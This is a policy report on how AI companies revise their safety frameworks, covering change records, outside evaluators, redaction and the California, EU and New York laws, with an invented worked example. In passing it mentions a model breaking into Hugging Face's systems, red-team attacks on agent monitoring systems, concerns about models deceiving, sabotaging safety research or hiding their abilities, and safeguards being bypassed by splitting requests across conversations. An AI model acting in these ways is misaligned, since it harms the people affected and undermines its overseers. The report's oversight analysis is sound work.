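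| Obligation removed | What the old version required and the new one does not | Outside testing for models that score 50–59% |
| Past decisions | Releases that the new version would have treated differently | One model, released in October with a score of 54% |
| Pending decisions | Models under assessment, and the version that governs each | One model with a score of 57%, still under the old threshold |
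| Comments | Main objections and the company's answers | Three objections, all answered |
| Review date | When the company will check whether the change worked | 1 January |

The evidence should be detailed enough for readers to redo the reasoning. If none of 40 volunteers succeeds, the true success rate is unlikely to be above about 7 per cent. With only 10 volunteers, it could still be as high as 26 per cent, so that result would be a poor basis for loosening a threshold.

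The fields for removed obligations and pending decisions let readers judge whether a revision is quiet rebaselining without hunting for unpublished scores.

The company should open an entry in the record when it proposes a change, and add to it later without deleting anything. It should correct any mistake in a new entry. Each entry can also include the cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one. Anyone who altered an old entry would then have to alter every later one too, and the altered entries would no longer match the copies that outsiders had saved.

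### What companies publish now

Anthropic already publishes much of this record. By 29 April 2026, its updates page had all seven versions of its policy, with redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1 and 3.2 but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. A redline of a complete rewrite like version 3.0 would be nearly all red, so a table showing each old obligation next to its replacement or the word "removed" would be more useful.

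Documents about the same revision can also give readers different impressions. Anthropic wrote on its updates page that neither of the changes in version 3.1 significantly altered the policy's substance, but in the policy's own changelog it described some of the changes as substantive.

The updates page also has two related entries from February 2026. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's job, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped that threshold and the affirmative case tied to it. In the meantime, Anthropic had published a report on the model's sabotage risk, which addressed some of the same issues. But the entry for version 3.0 does not mention the dropped threshold. A field for pending decisions would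 have made the company connect the two entries.

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic included a section on changes to its policy since the previous report, much as the Defense Department must report a new baseline. The section covers the rewritten thresholds for automated research and novel weapons, the dates each report covers, redactions and governance.

Anthropic's record of its safety goals is also useful. In April 2026, it replaced a goal of launching ambitious research projects, which it had met, with more detailed goals for those projects. GovAI notes that Anthropic said falling short of its goals would "reflect poorly" on it. That reputational pressure depends on keeping old goals visible, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the company met a goal that is no longer listed or abandoned it.

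Outsiders also keep records. METR's *Updates* includes a February 2025 list of company policies and a comparison of their contents, last updated that December. Such comparisons show how companies differ, but months can pass between editions. A tracker could save a copy of every policy page each day and publish any changes. It would catch unannounced edits, but not pending internal decisions or changes in how staff run a test.

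### Who may look inside

To check those, somebody needs access to private evidence, and the terms of that access affect how much their findings are worth.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the three METR reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But they worked only from the company's internal Risk Report.

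If a company can veto the publication of reviews, even those it allows are weaker evidence that its models are safe. If it blocked every critical review, all the published ones would be favourable, however dangerous its models were. Announcing each review when it begins, with its scope and terms, would largely solve this, because people would notice if a review never appeared.

METR had already run a pilot in which companies could not block the public report. It began in February 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and led to the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. But any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information. Each could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned redactions only when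 it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions.

METR acknowledged that needing the companies' cooperation affected its work. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced closer access for a METR team on 15 October. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that the six evaluators can use internal tools on almost the same terms as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) says Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access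 to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Some checks go beyond reading documents. In March 2026, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff attacked Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents. In October, it published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities, which a review of a written report would probably have missed.

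*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority.

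METR does lack the authority to stop a release, but an evaluator can expose quiet rebaselining without that power if it can publish what it finds. The evidence on METR's independence is mixed. It publicly found Anthropic's February evidence inadequate and caught a miscounted survey answer, but its account of the pilot shows that it also holds back. The staffing problem may ease, since METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

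A company can also reduce its dependence on any one evaluator. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If a second evaluator can repeat the first one's tests, an overly favorable reading of the results is easier to detect. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

### When the key evidence stays secret

Even without a veto, a company can still withhold the evidence behind a review's conclusions. For the two reviews METR published on 5 November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR could share its main conclusions about the speed of Anthropic's research, but not most of the key evidence. It listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned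 that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing secrets. METR's own view was also incomplete because, as Lorica points out, it lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

With a redaction statement, readers know that something important is missing from the published evidence, which they might otherwise take for the whole case. But they still have to rely on the evaluator's judgement. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

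In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra objects to this kind of dependence, arguing that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie but should not have to trust their judgment on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence, AI companies can learn from one another's methods, which they find difficult to share privately. Scientists who do not profit from faster development can join the debate over standards. Readers can also tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly. Cotra accepts that companies will need some redactions to protect intellectual property.

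She also thinks that most of the safety claims companies make are too imprecise to verify at all. A preserved threshold helps here, because an evaluator can answer a narrow question about it without publishing the secret evidence. For each model, the evaluator could state:

- whether the model crossed the original and current thresholds (yes, no or "cannot tell");
- whether that answer depends on redacted evidence;
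- what kind of evidence it was, such as test scores or a staff survey;
- whether the hidden evidence suggests more or less danger than the published evidence.

The last of these would reveal little to a rival, but it would tell readers which way to adjust their own estimates.

Redaction statements can miss evidence that a company never included. METR (2026) noted in its updated review of Anthropic's February Risk Report that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions. Yet the report relied heavily on private test suites, internal monitoring and a staff survey, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that material out. METR had examined redactions for two other reviews. It saw the full and redacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and found the redactions justified on balance. It also saw the full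 text for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). A company should mark every omission that a conclusion depends on, including material that was never in the report.

### Compliance reviews and staff reports

Evaluators who study a model may not check whether the company followed its own procedures. A yearly compliance review can check whether tests ran on time, the right people signed and the full notice period passed. But a company can follow its procedures and still make poor judgements. A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic's August report was on time and properly approved without asking whether "not yet by a factor of 2" gave readers a fair picture.

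Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024 and found four shortfalls. It had run one round of tests late, used weak methods for drawing out abilities, and replaced some of the specified autonomy tasks without updating the policy. In one area, its tests were not designed to provide the required safety margin for a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk.

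In three of the four cases, Anthropic responded partly by changing the policy. It extended the testing interval, clarified the rule on replacing tasks, and added a note that it could not yet make the predictions the safety margin required. Each change may have been sensible, but a compliance review can lead to easier rules as well as better compliance. The change record should therefore link every lapse to any revision that followed it.

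Staff often know about a problem long before a reviewer arrives. Anthropic has a policy for reporting breaches of its framework and protecting those who report them. An update published in March 2026 added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally about possible violations.

A channel for reporting violations is weak against quiet rebaselining because a properly approved revision violates nothing. An employee who thinks the company moved a threshold to suit a launch may have no breach to report. The company should accept complaints about revisions too, and let staff take them directly to an outside evaluator or a director with no product responsibilities. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could be a suitable recipient, since version 3.2 of the policy lets it request an external review of a Risk Report.

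Publishing the yearly number of complaints and their outcomes would help outsiders somewhat. A year without complaints could mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody dared to complain, so evaluators should also interview staff without managers present.

### What a company can publish without helping rivals

Anthropic said its November redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. That is a safety argument as well as a commercial one, because faster rivals may also be less careful, but it is much stronger for some facts than for others.

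| Information | Main risk of publishing it | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold wording, pass mark and rule for uncertain results | Almost none | Everyone |
| Whether each released model crossed the original and current thresholds | Almost none | Everyone |
| Distance from the threshold, in broad bands | Rivals learn roughly how fast the company is moving | Everyone |
| Results for unreleased models | Rivals learn about launch plans | Evaluators at once, and everyone at release or after six months |
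| Exact scores on a private index | Rivals can track progress closely | Evaluators |
| Dangerous test questions | Misuse, or leaks into training data | Vetted evaluators, with a public fingerprint |
| Computing power, data and training methods | Rivals can copy them | Evaluators who need them |

Most facts about a threshold concern results rather than methods. A rival that hears a company is close to doubling the speed of its research would not learn how, but it would learn that automating research speeds it up and might invest more in automation. This is a good reason to publish ranges instead of exact figures.

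For the speed of research, the bands could be less than half the threshold, from half to 90 per cent of it, within 10 per cent either side of it, and more than 10 per cent above it. Anthropic's private estimate in August, just below two, would have fallen in the third band. Readers would have known how close the company was to the threshold without seeing its data. Brinsa's account makes clear that METR's figure of 1.97 for one leading indicator became public in November, although Anthropic could have redacted it. The delay may have made the figure less useful to rivals, but the figure was evidently not too sensitive to publish.

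Giving secrets to evaluators creates a security risk. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and restricts details of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codenames. Even so, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators who work on an AI company's hardware, as the METR team at Anthropic does, can leave the most sensitive files there.

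## What the law requires when a safety framework changes

Most of the protections described so far bind a company only if it chooses to adopt them. California has required a few of them since January 2026, and New York will follow in January 2027. In the European Union, regulators have been able to fine developers of the most advanced models since August 2026. Unlike the Nunn-McCurdy Act, which fixes the percentages that count as a breach, the new laws let AI companies write and change their own thresholds. They mainly cover what a company must disclose and whether it follows what it has published.

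### California's SB 53

California enacted Senate Bill 53, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, such a company must:

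- write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the way the company updates the framework;
- review the framework at least once a year;
- publish any "material modification" within 30 days, with a justification;
- publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by the day it releases a new model.

The company must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk or its compliance with its framework. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

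The duty to follow the framework does the most to discourage quiet rebaselining. A company that left its old threshold online while applying a weaker one internally would break the law even if no harm followed, so it has to change the published framework if it wants to change its practice. The company may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can. It must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later check what was left out.

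Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much about every 26 minutes. The act does not specify how to count violations, so a court might treat a misapplied threshold as one violation or as one for each model released under it.

The act also leaves most of a framework's content to the company. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), explains that because companies have much of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies gain powers to verify their claims. According to the report, California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be. That decision affects revisions because a company that publishes only general principles can change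 its tests without changing the published text.

### What "material" leaves open

SB 53 does not define a material modification, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out. If the invented company's framework included its pass mark, raising the mark would almost certainly count as one. But if the company promised only "appropriate laboratory tests" in the framework and put the mark in an internal manual, it could argue that it had not modified the framework at all. The act also does not address a series of small edits that together change a commitment's meaning.

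The 30-day rule lets a company change its framework before giving notice. A company could loosen a threshold on the first of the month, release a model under the new version on the third, and publish the change and its reasons on the 30th. This would carry some legal risk. The company would have to summarise the model's risk assessment by the day of release without misleading anyone. The attorney general could also argue that the published version binds the company until it publishes a replacement. The act does not specify which version applies between the change and its publication.

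The act does not set a standard for the justification either, so Anthropic's brief explanation for rewriting its weapons threshold in May 2026 might be enough. A company does not have to keep the old version online, provide a redline or list the decisions the new version would change. The act also does not expressly require a company to disclose whether its current models would have crossed the old threshold, which Anthropic left out in July.

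Some revisions fall outside SB 53 because they concern risks that the act does not count as catastrophic. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The risks covered by a political persuasion threshold, like the one OpenAI dropped in 2025, would rarely fit that definition.

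### Complaints and lawsuits

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that the model had reached OpenAI's High threshold for cyber capability. At that level, the Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

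OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but also called the wording "ambiguous". It said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report it published with the model. According to that report, the extra safeguards are necessary only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently on long tasks.

Unless OpenAI had always read the safeguard this way, it loosened the safeguard through a model's safety report, just when it needed the looser version, without changing the framework's text. OpenAI had also moved long-range autonomy to its list of research topics in 2025, so the safeguard would depend on an ability with no fixed threshold in the framework. California could address such cases by treating any new interpretation that narrows a duty as a material modification.

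California's largest case against OpenAI began after one of the company's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, not after a change to the company's safety framework. The state opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), while continuing to monitor the wider industry's compliance with state law.

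California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in state court in San Francisco on 16 November (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026) also describes accusations of deceptive safety claims. Public nuisance and deception are older legal ideas that do not depend on a company having a safety framework. The case may therefore end without clarifying what counts as a material modification, and no court appears to have ruled on that question.

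### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms the models could cause. The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary and does not prove compliance with the act, but most of these developers have signed.

The Code has more detailed rules on revisions than SB 53. A signatory must reassess its framework every 12 months after putting a model on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework, or its own adherence to it, has been materially undermined. Such grounds can include a serious incident, a near miss, or a safeguard that is becoming less effective. The signatory must consider whether the framework suits the models it expects to have over the next year. It must also list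 every failure to follow the framework, explain why each happened, and plan a remedy for any that could recur.

Every update needs a changelog that describes how and why the company changed the framework, with a version number and date. Minor edits are not exempt, so a company cannot avoid recording a change by calling it immaterial. The company must give the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, unredacted access within five business days of confirming the update.

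Two further rules restrict the content of a revision:

- For the main risks, the framework must have measurable tiers of danger, including at least one that the company's model has not yet reached. It must also outline the safeguards for each tier. This resembles Anthropic's abandoned promise to define ASL-4.
- Signatories must always assess certain risks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document based mainly on the Code, names them as cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

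The second rule limits a company's freedom to remove a risk category. OpenAI could remove persuasion from its voluntary policy, and Anthropic could remove radiological and nuclear risks, but a signatory to the Code would still have to assess the risks from harmful manipulation and from radiological and nuclear weapons.

The Code also lets a signatory continue developing, selling or using a model only if the signatory has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. The signatory writes, applies and can revise the criteria for that decision, but it must justify them to the AI Office and include a safety margin.

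Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "as necessary", so the AI Office might receive a full changelog that the public never sees. Even the AI Office may receive an update after the company has begun using it.

#### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand information, test models, require new safeguards, and restrict or recall models. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Enforcement for models that were already on the market does not begin until 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

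The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes private technical discussions with companies as the preferred tool, with formal powers, including fines, reserved for when those fail. Discussions may correct a weak revision quickly, but outsiders might never learn that the AI Office objected. The office may also lack the staff to read every changelog closely. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

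### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing amendments with the legislature. She had objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

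The final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's rules on yearly reviews, material modifications and misleading statements almost word for word. "Material modification" is undefined there too, and a company again has 30 days to publish one. The differences mostly make New York's law somewhat stricter:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| What the framework must describe | How the company "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how the company "handles" each topic |
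| Schedule for reporting risks from in-house use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the company specifies | Every three months, or another schedule the state office agrees to |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Power to add disclosure rules | Not given for framework revisions | The state office may add reporting and publication duties |

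The last difference could affect revisions most. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will enforce the act's reporting rules, and one rule specifically suggested in the act would require companies to send the office their frameworks. The office could probably also require a redline, or a statement of the obligations that a revision removes, if it found that this would improve safety and transparency. It would be harder for the office to justify a rule that barred companies from loosening a framework until after public notice, because its power covers reporting and publication rather than the content of a framework.

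Under New York's RAISE Act, only the state attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its safety framework, so customers and rival companies cannot. California protects staff who assess serious AI risks from retaliation when they report violations, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. The RAISE Act has no equivalent section.

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A federal law could override all these state rules, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law overrides it.

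### The legal document and the voluntary one

Companies have responded to the new laws partly by writing separate documents, such as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework and Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI also kept its Preparedness Framework, which it says includes practices "that go beyond current legal requirements".

A company has good reasons to keep its voluntary safety policy separate from the document it writes for regulators. Regulators need a document that follows the statute's list of topics, while a voluntary policy can be more ambitious and experimental. If every ambition became legally binding, the company's lawyers would advise it to include fewer. But readers of the voluntary policy may assume that its promises have legal force.

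It is uncertain whether SB 53 requires companies to follow their voluntary safety frameworks as well as the one they designate under the law. It requires a company to follow "its own frontier AI framework", which it defines broadly as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The Preparedness Framework and the Responsible Scaling Policy both seem to fit that definition. An attorney general could add that OpenAI can hardly disown the Preparedness Framework in court when it calls that document the foundation of its approach. OpenAI could answer that the law requires one framework, that it has designated a different document, and that the Preparedness Framework contains measures no law demands. OpenAI probably has the better argument if the designated document is complete and does not refer to the voluntary one for its thresholds. If it does refer to the voluntary one, the promises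 it relies on may become binding too.

A voluntary promise can also matter indirectly, because SB 53 bans misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they appear in. A company that described a safeguard as active when it was not could be liable even if no law required the safeguard. A promise about the future is harder to challenge as misleading, because the company may have meant it and later changed its mind.

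The split also gives a company a new way to loosen a commitment. It could move a threshold, word for word, from its legal document to its voluntary one. The promise would still be on its website, but the attorney general might no longer be able to enforce it. A change record should therefore cover both documents and treat such a move as a loosening.

Companies could avoid much of the confusion by using a single document. METR's example framework has a key that shows which passages derive from the EU Code, which derive from SB 53, and which neither law directly requires. METR does not present the framework's contents as a recommendation, but the labels would let readers see which promises a company has made under legal pressure and which it could drop more easily.

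### Misleading investors and consumers

Older laws against deception apply to statements about safety whether or not a company has a framework. US securities law makes a company liable for materially false or misleading statements in a prospectus. Courts treat a fact as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important, so the term has a clearer meaning in securities law than in SB 53. The liability rule covers what Anthropic wrote about its automated research threshold in its November 2026 filings.

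Securities law protects people who buy shares. A company could tell investors that it had weakened a safeguard to launch sooner, and they might welcome the news. If the company hid the change and the share price fell when the truth came out, investors would have a claim under this law, but the people the safeguard protected would not.

Consumer law has a similar limit, since it prohibits deceiving customers only about things that matter to their decisions. A company that advertised a safeguard and quietly removed it could face a claim, but a threshold for models it uses only in-house is less likely to affect whether anyone buys a subscription.

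State officials have nevertheless begun to use these laws. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the state claims that they knowingly released ChatGPT while concealing serious risks, and its attorney general accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. After the Hugging Face incident, a coalition of attorneys general told OpenAI in a letter that it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

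The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the national ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, has also opened an inquiry. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reported that the agency had sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026) reported that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies. Regulators could use an inquiry like this to obtain drafts and messages that explain why a company moved a threshold. None of the framework laws requires companies to publish those records.

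These cases may also make companies more cautious about publishing precise commitments, since a vague promise is harder to break. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces that risk. A company with a complete change record would also have evidence that it disclosed a revision openly.

### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments for this purpose. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, November 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.

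Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

The audits could help against quiet rebaselining if the standards required auditors to examine every loosened threshold and compare results under the old and new versions. If the standards covered only whether a company has procedures and follows them, an auditor could approve a badly justified revision that had the required signatures. Companies also choose and presumably pay their auditors, so the terms of appointment will matter as much as the standards.

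### Which protections are compulsory

The table covers the three regimes that regulate safety frameworks directly. The EU column applies to companies that have signed the Code.

| Design feature | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds set in advance | Partly required: the company describes its approach | Required: measurable tiers, one of them not yet reached | Partly required: the company describes its approach in detail |
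| Following the current framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Stopping when safeguards fall short | Partly required: only if the framework promises it | Required, but the company judges whether the risk is acceptable | Partly required: only if the framework promises it |
| Reasons for a revision | Required if the change is material | Required for every update | Required if the change is material |
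| Public notice before a loosening | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Independent check of a new threshold | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Results under the original and current thresholds | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Permanent public change record | Partly required: new text and reasons | Partly required: a changelog, which the public may not see | Partly required: new text and reasons |
| Assessment results at each release | Required, in summary | Partly required: a report to the AI Office, with public summaries "as necessary" | Required, in summary |
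| Yearly check that the company followed its framework | Absent | Required, but the company does it | Absent |

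## A model commitment, worked through with numbers

A company that wants the protections the law leaves out can write them into its own framework.

The clauses below are this report's own proposal for the invented company's promise about models that could help untrained people grow dangerous pathogens. Every three months, 25 untrained volunteers use the company's newest model to attempt 20 harmless laboratory tasks.

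| Clause | Text |
|---|---|
| Frozen original | The company keeps the first version of this commitment online, with its test, scoring rules and cryptographic fingerprint. Within 14 days of each round of tests, it publishes the results under both the original and the current version. |
| Warning and breach levels | A model reaches the warning level when volunteers complete an average of 30 per cent of the tasks. It reaches the breach level when the upper end of the 95 per cent interval is 50 per cent or more. Releasing an untested model, or testing 30 days late, is also a breach. |
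| Uncertainty rule | Once testers have reasonable cause to think a model has reached a level, the company has 30 days to decide, or until the planned release if that is sooner. If it has not decided by then, it treats the model as having reached the level. |
| Consequence | At the warning level, the company tells the public within seven days and starts building the safeguards. At the breach level, it also suspends release, wider in-house use and training for new abilities. Work resumes only when outside evaluators have certified the facts and a named director has signed the board's decision to continue. |
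| Amendment rule | A tightening takes effect at once. A loosening needs 30 days' public notice, board approval and one round of tests under both versions, and it may go no further than an outside evaluator's own estimate. It does not cover models already under assessment. Replacing a number with a description counts as a loosening. |
| Change record | The company lists every change separately, with its direction, old and new wording, reason, approver, and effect on past and pending decisions. Rejected proposals stay on the list. |
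| Outside check | An evaluator sees the full results every quarter and publishes an opinion that the company cannot veto. Once a year, it also checks that the company has followed these clauses. |

Most of these clauses draw on the record of weapons programmes and earlier AI frameworks, but the rule about listing every change separately also has newer evidence. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks with the companies' accounts of what they had changed. In the eight revisions that came with an account but no redline, Zhu counted 392 material changes. The accounts omitted 30 per cent of them entirely, and for another 34 per cent mentioned the commitment or its general topic without making clear what had changed.

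Companies' accounts also failed to identify 70 per cent of the weakened commitments, compared with 52 per cent of the strengthened ones. A redline helps, but in the only redlined revision Zhu traced, it left unclear whether two of the five material changes tightened or loosened the commitments. The change record therefore also states the direction of each change.

Zhu was the only human who classified the changes. Language models repeated the work, and their results often differed from Zhu's on which changes a company had only partly announced. The results matched Zhu's much more closely on which changes it had left out, so the 30 per cent figure is probably the more reliable.

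### Eighteen months under the clauses

All the figures in this example are invented. Each score in the table is an average, with the upper end of its 95 per cent interval in brackets. Model E appears twice because the company tests an early version and then the one it plans to release.

| Month | Model | Original test | Result | Corrected test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 21% (31%) | Below warning | – | – |
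| 3 | B | 28% (38%) | Below warning | – | – |
| 6 | C | 36% (46%) | Warning | 29% (40%), calculated later | Below warning |
| 9 | D | 38% (48%) | Warning | 31% (42%) | Warning |
| 12 | E, early version | 43% (53%) | Breach | 37% (48%) | Warning |
| 15 | E, release version | 49% (59%) | Breach | 43% (54%) | Breach |

In month 0, the head of safety signs the result for model A and the company publishes the score. Readers see one set of figures because the original version is still the current one.

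Model C reaches the warning level in month 6. The company announces this within seven days. The head of safety orders further tests and starts work on the safeguards, which will take six months. The company can still release model C, because the upper end of the interval is below 50 per cent.

The further tests show that two of the 20 tasks are faulty. Volunteers can complete them without any AI model because the instructions printed on the laboratory kits give away the answers. The outside evaluator repeats those two tasks with 20 volunteers of its own, and 19 complete both. In month 7, the company proposes dropping the two tasks and keeping the threshold at half of the remaining 18.

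This correction is honest, but it also loosens the commitment. A volunteer now has to complete nine real tasks, which together with the two easy ones would make 11 out of 20 on the original test, or 55 per cent. The company publishes that figure with its proposal. The evaluator agrees with the change, the board approves it in month 8, the company runs both versions in month 9, and the correction takes effect in month 10. Until then the company follows the original test, so it keeps working on the safeguards even though model C's corrected score is below the warning level.

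In month 12, the early version of model E has crossed the original threshold but not the current one. The company therefore has to publish an awkward statement: "This model would need outside testing before release under the original version, but not under the current one." Readers can look up the two faulty tasks and decide whether they explain the difference.

#### A loosening proposed before a launch

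The company plans to release model E in month 16. The model's scores are rising by about six points a round, so staff expect it to breach the current threshold in month 15. In month 13, the head of product proposes raising the threshold from half of the 18 tasks to two-thirds, arguing that people who complete only half could not carry out the whole procedure.

The company publishes the proposal, the evidence and a list of the decisions the proposal would affect. On the original test, the new threshold would equal 14 tasks out of 20, or 70 per cent. Readers can therefore see that two revisions would have raised the threshold from 50 per cent to 55 and then to 70.

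The evaluator studies 12 volunteers who completed between half and two-thirds of the tasks. Three of them then complete the whole procedure with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen. With so few volunteers, the true success rate could be from about 5 to 57 per cent, too wide a range to justify a looser threshold. The evaluator keeps its own estimate at half the tasks, so the board has to reject the proposal, which it does in month 14. The company adds the rejection to its change record.

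Even with the evaluator's support, the change would not have helped model E, because testers had already begun to assess it. Excluding models already under assessment from such changes removes much of the temptation to revise a threshold just before a launch.

#### The breach

In month 15, model E's average is 43 per cent and the upper end of its interval is 54 per cent, so it has now crossed both thresholds. The company announces the breach and suspends the release, wider in-house use and training for new abilities.

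The safeguards are ready because the company began building them in month 6. Within two weeks, the outside testers get round them by spreading a dangerous request over several conversations. The company publishes the cause and fixes the flaw, and a second attempt fails. The evaluators certify the results, the board votes to continue and a named director signs the decision. Model E goes on sale in month 18, two months late.

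The testers in this example found a serious flaw, which makes the delay look worthwhile. If they had found nothing, the company would have lost two months of sales in return for better evidence that its model was safe.

### The same loosening without the clauses

Suppose the company has no such clauses and sees the same score in month 15. A week before the launch, it changes "half of the tasks" to "two-thirds of the tasks" in its framework and announces that it has "refined its biology evaluations to reflect real-world risk".

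| | With the clauses | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Model E's score | 43%, with an interval of 32–54% | "Below the threshold" |
| Result under the original version | Crossed | Not published |
| Result under the version before the change | Crossed | Not published |
| Evidence for the change | Published, with the evaluator's objection | One sentence from the company |
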